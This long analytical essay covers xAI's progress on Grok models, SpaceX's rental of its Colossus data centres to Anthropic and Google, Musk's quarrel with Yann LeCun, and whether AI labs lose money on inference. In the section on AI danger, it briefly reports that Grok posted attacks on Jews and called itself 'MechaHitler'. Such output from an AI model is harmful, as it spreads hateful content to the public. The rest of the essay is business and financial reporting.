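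LeCun's verdict can be defended on the grounds that a new model can owe a lot to people who have left. Training has several stages, and xAI may still have been building on the founders' work on the first stage in the summer. The company's description of Grok 4.6 partly supports this. xAI credits a longer "supplemental training run", better example answers and more practice at agent tasks, all of which improve an existing model. A team can make that kind of progress without being able to pretrain a strong new model from scratch.

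Grok 4.7 is better evidence that the new team can compete, since xAI built it on a new and larger base model (the product of pretraining). xAI has not said when it began that work, so Kroiss may have helped plan it. But others had to finish the model after he left, and it beat Grok 4.6 on every test in xAI's table.

Grok 4.8 is a harder test, and it has gone less well. In September Musk said the model had 2.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and would finish training that week. On 10 November he said it had only just moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. He may have meant only pretraining in September, in which case either pretraining took longer than he expected or reinforcement learning started late.

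He said this was because xAI had rewritten much of its training software, replacing widely used tools with its own code in C and C++, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). xAI had also extensively revised the example answers it uses for training.

The loss of its most experienced people could explain xAI's delay, but a rewrite on that scale would also slow down a fully staffed lab, and it may make later models faster to train. It is hard to tell from outside whether xAI is struggling to replace what the founders knew or has chosen to accept a delay of a few months in the hope of making up the time later.

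### Musk's concessions and his forecast for Grok 5

Musk has acknowledged that xAI trails Anthropic. In September 2025 he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". In July 2026, the week Grok 4.5 came out, he wrote on X, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and called it "obviously currently the leader in AI". He added that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

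He was replying to a user who suggested he could "kill" Anthropic if he wanted to. Anthropic rents computing power from him, so he had a commercial reason to be gracious. But he was also praising a competitor in the week he launched his own model, which could have hurt the launch, and the test scores supported his praise.

In November, Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He added that Grok 4.8's current state did not impress him, although its scores were improving. He and LeCun therefore agree that Grok is behind, but they disagree about whether it can catch up.

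Grok 4.8 was still not generally available in early December. Musk had promised limited access for some users of Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for office work, in mid-November, followed by a week or two of final adjustments. At the end of November, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) listed the model as reportedly in testing, with no price, benchmark results or release date. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, wrote on 6 December that Musk's window had passed and that the best clue to a launch date was a teaser image with a faint "9" in one corner, which some people read as 9 December. xAI had not confirmed a launch date. It had not released a flagship model in the eleven weeks since 21 September, after releasing three in the eleven weeks up to that date.

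In September, Musk said that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. In November, he predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by about 10 February 2027. What happened to the Grok 4.8 schedule gives some reason to doubt these forecasts.

Opus 5.5, the model xAI aims to beat, was already leading the rankings in October, and Anthropic will probably improve on it before February. Even if Grok 5 arrives on time and is as good as Musk says, xAI will have beaten a model that is at least three months old, and may still be about as far behind Anthropic as it was in August.

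## Why xAI rents its data centres to rivals

By May 2026 xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, the newer of its two data centres in Memphis. It was also renting part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, the company Musk hopes Grok 5 will overtake. Both facts come from SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). LeCun thinks renting out the data centres is the only way Musk can recoup their cost. SpaceX has since published accounts for the first nine months of 2026, which include five months of Anthropic's rent. The accounts support LeCun's view that xAI earned little by itself, but offer less support for his explanation of why Musk rented to others.

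### How a data centre earns back its cost

The owner of an AI data centre spends most of the money before the centre opens, on chips, buildings, cooling and power equipment. Accountants spread this capital expenditure over the years they expect the equipment to last and charge each year's share, called depreciation, against profit. The charge is the same whether the chips are busy or idle. Chips lose value even when idle, because newer ones do the same work for less and lower the price customers will pay to use the old ones.

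Suppose an AI chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building and the network, and lasts five years. To cover that cost, it has to earn $1.14 an hour if it runs around the clock, or $2.28 for each hour of use if it runs half the time. Electricity might add 12 cents an hour, so switching off an idle chip saves only about a tenth of the cost of owning and running it. An owner with spare chips is therefore better off renting them out at almost any price above the cost of power.

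AI labs often have spare chips. Training uses many chips at once, then far fewer while researchers study the results and decide what to try next, according to The Information. Inference is steadier because it serves users all day, so a lab with many users can keep its chips busier. Tom's Hardware cited reports that Colossus 1 may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed.

### The two data centres

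Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and over 300 megawatts of capacity. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* noted that the chips belong to several generations, including the H100, H200 and GB200. This mixture is awkward for training because thousands of chips work on the same calculation and exchange results after each step, so the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones.

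Bloomberg reported that SpaceX also had trouble with delays between machines and ageing network equipment. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* concluded from this that SpaceX rented out the site because it could not make it work for Grok, not because it had spare capacity. The prospectus describes the deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". The two accounts are compatible, since xAI may have left chips unused because they were poorly suited to its work. Anthropic uses the site mainly for inference, where a small group of similar chips can answer each request, so the mix of chips matters much less.

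Colossus 2 uses only Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 gigawatts of total AI capacity at the end of June, up from 0.4 a year earlier. The AI segment spent about $33 billion on capital projects over those twelve months, or about $33 million per added megawatt. The true cost per megawatt is lower, because some of the money went into data centres that were still unfinished.

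An early draft of the prospectus gave a much lower cost for the first two groups of machines at Colossus 2, $2.7 million per megawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggested on that basis that SpaceX could earn back its spending in under a month. But SpaceX was spending about twelve times as much per megawatt, so the draft figure presumably covers the buildings and power supply but not the chips.

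### The rental contracts

Anthropic announced on 6 May that it would rent all of Colossus 1, and by June the contracts also covered part of Colossus 2. The companies then enlarged the deal over the summer and autumn. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its own stock market listing. The Google terms come from a regulatory filing described in *Google follows Anthropic in signing a compute deal with SpaceX* (2026). A dash means these sources gave no figure.

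| Contract | Capacity | Price per month | Term | Right to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 chips | $1.25 billion, less in May and June | May 2026 to May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | – | About $3.1 billion from December | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from January 2027 for one contract and March 2027 for the other |
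| Google | – | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | SpaceX's contracts generally allow 90 days' notice after an initial period |

SpaceX also has smaller tenants. Reflection AI, a startup that builds open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), got access to new chips at Colossus 2 in June, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by measuredai. Cursor began using Colossus 2 in April, before SpaceX bought the company, and supplied data and intellectual property instead of cash.

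Under the June terms, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month for each chip, or $5.27 an hour. The $50,000 chip in the example would earn back its cost in 13 months, before power and staff, and three years of rent would cover it nearly three times over. But the contract guaranteed SpaceX only about six months of rent, for the first three months and then the notice period. That is less than half the price of the chip, so the lease would be a poor one for SpaceX if Anthropic left early.

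Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX also had a legal reason to stress how easily it could end the deal. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts in full, which a company must do if its business depends substantially on them. SpaceX answered that it could use the capacity for its own models, or easily find other customers because frontier AI compute was in short supply.

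### Google's rent and the first-quarter loss

When LeCun spoke, several outlets reported Google's rent of $920 million a month next to the AI segment's first-quarter operating loss of $2.5 billion. Over a year, the rent comes to about $11 billion and the loss, at the first-quarter rate, to about $10 billion. These figures alone don't show that Google's rent would put the segment in profit.

SpaceX made the loss between January and March, but Google's payments only began in October, when the segment was much larger. How much the rent reduces a loss also depends on where the chips come from. If they were idle in March, their depreciation is already in the first-quarter loss, and SpaceX keeps nearly all of the rent. If SpaceX has to buy new chips for Google, its costs rise along with its revenue.

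If Google pays the same price per chip as Anthropic did in June, its rent would cover roughly 240,000 chips. At $50,000 each, new chips would add $2.4 billion a year in depreciation and about $250 million in electricity. Subtracting those costs from the $11 billion leaves $8.4 billion, which is less than the segment's loss of about $10 billion, so it would still lose money.

SpaceX would also have to pay $12 billion for the chips before Google paid anything. Borrowing that much at 5.9%, the average rate on the $25 billion of bonds SpaceX issued in June, would cost about $700 million a year in interest, on top of the operating loss. The company as a whole paid $629 million in interest in the second quarter.

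Depreciation is also easy to overlook in the way SpaceX presents its results. Its second-quarter release highlights that the AI segment made $1.1 billion in adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation and the shares a company gives its staff. With those costs included, the segment lost $1.3 billion. Depreciation is much of the cost that the rent is supposed to recover, because the business consists largely of expensive chips with short lives.

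### The accounts since LeCun spoke

In 2025 the AI segment lost about twice its revenue, which Tunguz put at $3.2 billion. The 2026 figures come from SpaceX's second-quarter release and from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment also includes the social network X and, since August, Cursor.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
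|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Rent | None from Anthropic or Google | $1.6 billion | About $5.0 billion from Anthropic alone |
| Operating result | Loss of $2.47 billion | Loss of $1.26 billion | Profit, probably above $0.4 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $7.7 billion | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

SpaceX's third-quarter filing does not list the rent separately, but it shows that "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of the company's total revenue of $14.6 billion. Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US government used to be SpaceX's largest customer.

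Stanciuc also reported that the AI segment had made its first profit. The size of that profit can be estimated from figures in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, including $2.37 billion from satellite internet, so AI and rockets together made about $0.42 billion. The rocket business lost money in both earlier quarters. If it did so again, the AI segment made more than that.

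The rent turned the loss into a profit within two quarters, before Google had paid anything, but it fell far short of paying for new construction. Anthropic paid SpaceX about $6.6 billion over nine months, while the segment spent $40 billion on capital projects. From December, Anthropic and Google together are due to pay around $48 billion a year, but in the third quarter SpaceX was spending on AI construction at a rate of $66 billion a year. Analysts expect the company's total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, according to Gerut.

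### Whether rent is the only way

In the first quarter, before Anthropic began paying rent, the AI segment brought in $818 million, including Grok subscriptions and $343 million of advertising on X. That covered little more than half of the segment's $1.5 billion in depreciation, leaving nothing for power, salaries or research. Without the rent, the second quarter would have been no better. LeCun was right in June that xAI's own business was not recouping the cost of its data centres.

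Income from other sources has grown since. Excluding Anthropic's $5 billion, third-quarter income was about $2.5 billion, including $538 million from advertising on X and $608 million from Cursor. The remaining $1.4 billion or so includes Grok and X subscriptions and rent from smaller tenants such as Reflection AI, so Grok earned at most that much. SpaceX attributed part of the growth to greater adoption of Grok.

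That $2.5 billion is more than the segment's second-quarter depreciation of $1.9 billion, but depreciation has probably risen since, and Cursor has its own costs to cover. SpaceX also had to buy Cursor before it could use Cursor's revenue to help pay for Colossus.

Government contracts bring little revenue to the AI segment. SpaceX announced more than $6 billion of them in the second quarter, but they are for its Starshield satellites, whose revenue it reports under its satellite internet business. 杨 reports in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* that a second large customer, which may be several agencies combined, supplied 16.6% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Most of that money probably paid for launches and satellite services.

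xAI can also use the chips to train Grok. If Grok 5 attracts enough customers, the chips that trained it will earn back their cost, though later than rented chips would. So "only way" was close to the truth about the money coming in last June, but too strong a claim about what xAI could ever do with its data centres.

### Defeat or good business

LeCun took the rental deals as a sign that xAI had lost. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) had already suggested in May that xAI might be "waving the white flag" in the race to build frontier models, and pointed out that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months earlier. A lab that expects to win would normally want its chips for itself. Anthropic was so short of chips that it had been limiting customers' use of Claude.

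Anthropic's shortage also supports the opposite view, that Musk had something scarce to sell and got a very good price for it. Anthropic relaxed its limits as soon as it announced the deal, and Google said it needed SpaceX's capacity because demand for its business AI service was even higher than expected. An owner with idle chips and no other takers would accept little more than the cost of electricity, but Anthropic was paying several times what the chips cost to own and run, which suggests that good alternatives were hard to find.

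SpaceX's building since then looks more like the expansion of a business it likes than an attempt to recover money it had already spent. In the two quarters after March it put another $32 billion into AI, and it said in its third-quarter filing that it is preparing more capacity for outside customers. Musk also argues that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out AI computing because it has income from satellites and rockets, while lenders have nearly stopped funding companies with no other substantial income.

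But a high rent doesn't show that xAI is doing well as a lab. Anthropic can afford to pay so much because it expects to earn more from each hour of computing than xAI could. Musk's decision to rent out the chips made sense partly because xAI had fallen behind. LeCun was therefore mostly right about xAI's position, though the deal was better for SpaceX than he made it sound.

### How much capacity xAI keeps

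If LeCun is right, xAI will probably rent out more and more of its data centre capacity, including the newest chips, without trying to get it back. If Musk is renting out scarce capacity to finance a lab that still intends to compete, xAI will probably keep its best chips for itself and train on more of them each year.

At first, xAI's own capacity grew even as it rented to tenants. Anthropic's 325,000 chips probably needed around half a gigawatt, judging by the power at Colossus 1. That left about 0.9 gigawatts of the June total for xAI and its smaller tenants, compared with a total of 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier. The AI segment spent $2.2 billion on research and development in the second quarter, almost twice the figure a year earlier, and SpaceX attributed the increase mainly to infrastructure.

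Compared with the first quarter, however, research spending fell by about $200 million, while the direct cost of serving customers rose by $650 million. A chip's depreciation presumably counts as a research cost when xAI's researchers use it, and as a cost of serving customers when Anthropic rents it. Some of the chips that Anthropic took over may therefore have been used for xAI's research before, though SpaceX hasn't confirmed this.

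The larger deal in October suggests that tenants have taken much more since. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 chips, well above the roughly 500,000 that The Information reported xAI had in total. The real number is probably lower, because newer chips are more powerful and should cost more to rent. Even so, Anthropic will be renting much more of SpaceX's capacity than it did in June, and both Anthropic and Reflection AI have machines at Colossus 2, where xAI trains Grok. There is no sign yet that this has slowed xAI. Musk blamed Grok 4.8's delay on rewritten software and did not mention a shortage of chips.

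Musk could take capacity back in 2027. SpaceX or Anthropic can give notice on one of their contracts from January and on the other from March, so SpaceX could have the chips from the first back in April and those from the second at the end of May. If Grok 5 does well, xAI will probably want at least some of them.

Anthropic may want to leave first. It expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on data centres with six other partners, and KSL reported in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* that the company cannot cancel most of those deals. The SpaceX contracts are much easier to end. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) described them as a bridge to that later capacity, and Google called its own deal "short-term".

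SpaceX's assurance that it could easily find new tenants is plausible if Anthropic leaves because its own data centres are ready. But if Anthropic left because its customers were buying less, other AI companies would probably need less computing power too, and SpaceX would be looking for tenants as rents fell, with chips it had barely begun to pay off.

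## Musk's reply and his long quarrel with LeCun

Musk has defended the rental business in public, but no outlet appears to have reported a direct reply from him to LeCun's remarks about it or the rest of xAI. He posts so often on X that the press could have missed a short reply. xAI and SpaceX did not comment when the interview came out, according to The Next Web.

The Next Web also mentioned, without a date, that Musk has called LeCun "out of touch with AI for a long time". Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over ‘blatantly false’ predictions* (2024), a reprint of a CNBC report, dates the remark to Monday 3 June 2024, two years before the interview it might seem to answer. It would be a weak answer anyway, because a scientist who had lost touch with language models could still know whether researchers want to work for Musk.

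Musk was not avoiding arguments that summer. In July he and Sam Altman accused each other of scamming investors after their companies launched rival models a day apart (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). Musk may have thought LeCun was not worth answering, or found it awkward to dispute the verdict after admitting in March that xAI had been badly built.

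### The mock job advertisement

The two men disagreed about AI before they began insulting each other. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that Musk had never expected anyone to heed it. A year later Musk wrote on X that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. According to Business Today (2024), LeCun replied that if this were true, AI systems could teach themselves to drive in 20 hours, "like any 17-year-old".

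The quarrel became personal on 27 May 2024. Musk had invited people to work at xAI if they believed in its mission to understand the universe, which he said required "maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta’s AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024).

LeCun, then at Meta, answered with a mock advertisement, which VentureBeat quoted. He told people to join xAI if they could stand a boss who claims that their work will be solved next year ("no pressure"), claims that it will kill everyone and must be paused ("yay, vacation for 6 months!"), and professes to love the truth while spreading conspiracy theories on his own platform.

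When LeCun told another user that he was a scientist, not a business or product person, Musk said LeCun was "just following orders". Musk then asked what "science" LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun answered that he had published over 80 technical papers since January 2022. "That's nothing, you're going soft," Musk wrote, and told him to try harder. LeCun later called the exchange "holiday fun" (Gizmodo, 2024).

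Eighty papers in 29 months is nearly three a month, a rate that only a senior scientist working with many teams could manage. The count shows that LeCun was still active in research, but it doesn't measure how much the papers mattered.

They also argued about convolutional neural networks, the technique LeCun is best known for. LeCun wrote that every driver-assistance system used them, and Musk replied that Tesla hardly used them any more. LeCun asked how Tesla could interpret camera images in real time without them. Musk may well have been right, since other kinds of network can do this, but outsiders could not check because Tesla has not published the full design of its software.

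### Whether unpublished research is science

The next day LeCun wrote, "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science." According to Benzinga, he argued that research has to be correct, reproducible and described in enough detail for others to repeat it, because otherwise the method may be flawed and nobody will build on the results. He added that people who kept their research to themselves would "die bitter and forgotten". In the version EMEA Tribune quoted, he said those who turned it into a product "might die rich", though still a bit bitter.

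Musk mocked the definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had a low opinion of both Meta's and xAI's chatbots, thought Musk was right about this and right to insist that products matter. Marcus wrote that companies do plenty of science without publishing it, and that plenty of published work isn't very good.

Marcus gave LeCun a point for saying that Musk was damaging his own legacy with his politics, conspiracy theories and hype. Marcus took the point away for the petty phrase "bitter and forgotten", since Musk's electric cars and reusable rockets will be remembered. LeCun regained a point for the idea that human-level AI will need more basic science, which Marcus thought LeCun had only hinted at. The final score was 1–1, although Marcus thought LeCun deserved to lose another point for starting the fight.

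Marcus was not an ally of Musk. He had offered to bet $100,000 against Musk's forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in all areas, would arrive by 2029 (Marcus, 2022).

LeCun's definition was too strict, because a company can reproduce its own results in private. His better argument was the practical one, that new technology rests on years or decades of shared research. This holds for Musk's products too, since Tesla's driving software and Grok both depend on methods that other people published.

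### False predictions, secrecy and politics

LeCun set out his complaints more fully on Sunday 2 June 2024. Shibu quoted him in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash* as saying that ambitious visions are great but that "blatantly false predictions" are counterproductive and sometimes illegal. His examples included AGI "next year" and a million robotaxis by 2020. Musk posted a meme parodying LeCun's posts instead of answering directly.

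LeCun was right about the robotaxis. Musk promised them to investors in 2019, and Newsio noted that Tesla had not delivered any five years later. In *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality*, Wayt (2025) listed robotaxis, robots and AI models among the promises Musk's companies were about to miss that year.

LeCun also accused Musk of making his scientists work in secret, and wrote that secrecy "discourages talents from joining the effort". The accusation was less fair to xAI, which had released the model behind Grok to the public in March 2024. VentureBeat observed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were secretive too, yet they had no obvious trouble hiring.

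On 3 June the argument turned to Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known scientist during the Covid-19 pandemic, whom Musk wanted prosecuted. LeCun called that demand anti-science. Musk unfollowed him on X and made the "out of touch" remark the same day. LeCun shared his publication list again and pointed out that Musk had only one technical paper, from 2019. Its byline lists Musk first and his brain-implant company, Neuralink, second, but none of the scientists.

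LeCun was harsher on other occasions. When Musk endorsed an attack on the *New York Times*, LeCun told him he was "the biggest threat to democracy in America today", according to Al-Sibai's *Godfather of AI Blasts Elon Musk*. In September 2024 he wrote of Musk, "I hate his lies." CleanTechnica (2024) objected that a lie is a statement the speaker knows is untrue. By that standard, Musk had lied a few times about Tesla's driving software, but most of his missed forecasts were simply wrong. LeCun's earlier phrase, "blatantly false predictions", was easier to defend because it made no claim about what Musk believed.

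### The word "researcher"

In July 2025 Musk abolished the job title "researcher" at xAI and made everyone an engineer. He called the distinction "a thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system". LeCun replied on LinkedIn that a company that judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria risks "killing breakthrough innovation", as The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research* reported. In his view, engineers work towards products and short-term goals, while breakthroughs need teams with a long horizon and little pressure from managers. He cited IBM Research, Xerox PARC and Bell Labs, where he had worked.

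This argument fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly. Both call their technical employees "members of technical staff" whether they do research or engineering, and they are the two companies LeCun later said xAI could not keep up with. He could answer that the title matters less than how a company judges the work. But the two companies have at least shown that a lab can build the best models without a separate title for researchers.

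### When AI will surpass people, and whether it is dangerous

Both men expect AI to surpass people eventually. In April 2024 Musk said AI smarter than the most intelligent human would arrive "probably next year, within two years". LeCun thought it would take longer and need a totally different technology from language models, according to The Independent's *‘Godfather of AI’ explains why today’s artificial intelligence ‘sucks’*. Musk's forecast has failed by his own account, since in September 2026 he was still describing AGI as something Grok 5 might achieve.

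Musk was wrong, but that doesn't necessarily make LeCun right. LeCun was still using the example of the 17-year-old driver in 2026, when MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* quoted him as saying that AI was "missing something big". In the same remarks he accepted that AI can pass the bar exam and win mathematical Olympiads. A system could surpass people at most intellectual work and still need far more than 20 hours to learn to drive. So he and Musk disagree partly about dates and partly about which abilities count.

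They disagree more about the danger of AI. Musk said in November 2023 that there was "some chance, above zero, that AI will kill us all". LeCun called people with such fears delusional, and wrote that it was too early to worry and "way too early" to regulate AI to prevent existential risks. His mock advertisement exaggerated Musk's view by presenting that chance as a certainty, but it raised a fair question about why anyone who believes in the danger would build the technology.

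One possible answer is that other companies will build it anyway, so a developer who takes the danger seriously should build it first. This would fit Musk's doubt that anyone would agree to a pause. In August 2026 he was still arguing that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did, though Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could not make sense of his reason.

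The argument works only if Musk's company is more careful than its competitors, but its record is poor. In the week of Grok 4's launch in July 2025, Grok posted attacks on Jews on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) wrote that Musk had put speed ahead of safety to catch up.

LeCun made much the same charge against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote that Amodei was a "doomer" who kept working on AGI anyway, and so was either dishonest or convinced that only he could be trusted with it. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quoted him calling Amodei "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", which is as rude as almost anything he has written about Musk.

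### From the 2024 warning to the 2026 claim

When LeCun posted his mock advertisement, ten of Musk's eleven co-founders still worked at xAI, and the press had not yet reported Kosic's exit. Because LeCun's warning about Musk came before the exodus, it is more impressive than one made in 2026 would have been, but it also shows that he had made up his mind about Musk as an employer long before the founders left.

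LeCun's reasons have since changed. In 2024 he complained of impossible deadlines, talk of doom, conspiracy theories and secrecy. In 2026 he said Musk had trouble hiring because of how he had treated the previous team. The complaint about deadlines, which LeCun worded as "solved next year (no pressure)", has held up best, since it resembles the "extremely hardcore" demands that reportedly burnt out xAI's researchers. Neither founders nor reporters gave secrecy as a reason for the exits.

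The 2024 warning at first proved a poor forecast of xAI's recruitment. Little more than a year later, the company had a team good enough to put Grok 4 at the top of a leading index. The 2026 claim has a firmer basis because candidates can now see what happened to that team. In 2024 they had mainly Musk's posts and his reputation at Tesla and Twitter to judge by.

LeCun also stood to gain each time. In 2024 Meta was competing with xAI for engineers, so discouraging them from joining xAI helped his employer. By 2026 he had his own startup, which presumably wants to hire some of the same people.

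### LeCun as a witness on xAI

LeCun dislikes Musk but has not dismissed all of his work. Even during their quarrel in 2024, he praised Musk's rockets, satellites and solar panels, and mentioned that he owned two Teslas. In June 2026 he again spoke well of SpaceX. This is some evidence that he can judge Musk's companies separately from Musk himself, but praising rockets was easy for him because he doesn't compete in that business.

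LeCun's treatment of Anthropic is better evidence that his low opinion of a company's head does not determine how he ranks its work. He despises Amodei's views and competes with Amodei's company, but he still named it among the labs that xAI could not match.

What LeCun knows about xAI is less clear. He has not worked there, and in the published remarks he named no one who had turned down a job. He may well have heard from such people, since he has spent decades in the field, but Gizmodo suggested that he might simply assume Musk treats everyone the way Musk treated him. In May 2026 LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives about AI and jobs, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful, as Fortune (2026) reported. His remarks about xAI deserve the same caution, since he is a founder talking about a rival.

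LeCun also tends to overstate reasonable points. Unpublished research is hard to trust, but he said it wasn't science. He described Musk as claiming that AI will kill everyone, when Musk saw only some chance of catastrophe. He also overstated his case when he said that rent was the "only way" to recoup the cost of the data centres.

He was more measured about hiring, and what insiders told reporters about the departures makes his claim believable. His flat "No, I don't" about competing at the frontier was riskier, since xAI briefly caught up with OpenAI that August.

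## Whether AI labs lose money on what they sell

Anyone who has an AI lab's accounts can check whether it is losing money. On 17 June, the day before CNBC published LeCun's interview, Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* that OpenAI's 2025 results had leaked and looked "pretty rough". Anthropic published its results in October and November, ahead of its stock market listing.

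LeCun did not distinguish a loss on each use from a loss over the year. Two formulas keep them apart:

- Gross margin = (revenue − inference cost) ÷ revenue
- Operating result = revenue − inference cost − training cost − staff and other costs

A hypothetical lab sells $10 billion of AI services in its first year. The table shows that year and two versions of the next, with sales doubling in both.

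| | Year 1 | Year 2, same training cost | Year 2, double the training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Inference | $6 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Training | $7 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Gross margin | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Operating result | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $8 billion |

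This lab never sells below cost, since it keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for inference. If it held training and other costs at $9 billion, it would break even at sales of $22.5 billion.

### Which prices went up

LeCun said that the prices of AI services were rising. Some were, but it depends on what the price is for.

AI labs charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass but has to run again for each token it writes, so output costs more to produce. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026).

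List prices mostly fell after LeCun spoke. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI also made aggressive price cuts. But a customer who always wanted the best model could still pay more per token, because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost twice as much as Opus 5.

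The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen much faster. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, found that matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions had become about 40 times cheaper each year, and that reaching other levels of performance had become between 9 and 900 times cheaper each year. In August 2026, Grok 4.6 nearly matched Opus 5 at less than half the price.

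Customers' total bills, however, rose. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April, according to a report in The Information cited by Cordle in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap*.

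LeCun's first premise is therefore right about customers' total spending but mostly wrong about the price of a given piece of work. His argument depends on that price, because when customers spend more by using more, the lab's costs rise along with its revenue.

### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

LeCun's second premise was that running costs are falling, but "not nearly fast enough". The labs don't publish what a token costs them to produce, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices. A lab can sell at a loss for a while, but prices could hardly have fallen 40-fold a year unless costs had fallen steeply too. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) expected better algorithms to keep making models many times cheaper to run each year.

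The cost of a finished task can rise even when the cost per token falls. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens and each million tokens costs the lab $6, so the task costs 60 cents. A year later, a million tokens costs $2, but the lab's new agent uses 500,000 tokens on the same task because it plans, calls tools and checks its work. The task now costs $1, two-thirds more than before.

Cordle cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as ordinary chatbots, so the fivefold increase in the example is at the low end. At 30 times, the task would cost ten times as much as it did at first.

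Whether this hurts the lab depends on how the customer pays. A lab that charges $4 per million tokens earns $2 on the longer task, of which $1 is profit. If the customer pays a flat monthly fee, the extra tokens bring in no revenue and the lab bears the whole added cost. The spread of agents therefore threatens labs that sell mainly flat subscriptions much more than those that charge by the token.

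### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion in 2025, according to audited documents Zitron describes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. If the cost of revenue is roughly what OpenAI spent on inference, its gross margin was 43%.

OpenAI also spent $19.2 billion on research and development (including training), $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion on administration. Its operating loss was $20.9 billion. LeCun was right that OpenAI was losing money, but it would still have lost $13.4 billion if inference had cost nothing.

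The 43% may be too high, because it depends on where OpenAI books the cost of computing for free ChatGPT users. Sevilla and colleagues cited reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users in 2025, out of more than $8 billion in total. They suspected that OpenAI counts the rest as marketing, and its marketing costs did rise fivefold that year. But OpenAI recorded $6 billion of its payments to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing, as cost of revenue and only about $0.5 billion as marketing, so any free use counted as marketing would have to run mostly on other companies' machines.

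If OpenAI's marketing budget does include $4 billion of free use, counting that as a cost of revenue lowers its gross margin to 12%. Even if the whole marketing budget had been spent running ChatGPT, revenue would have fallen only about $160 million short of the combined cost. OpenAI therefore covered its inference costs in 2025, or came very close.

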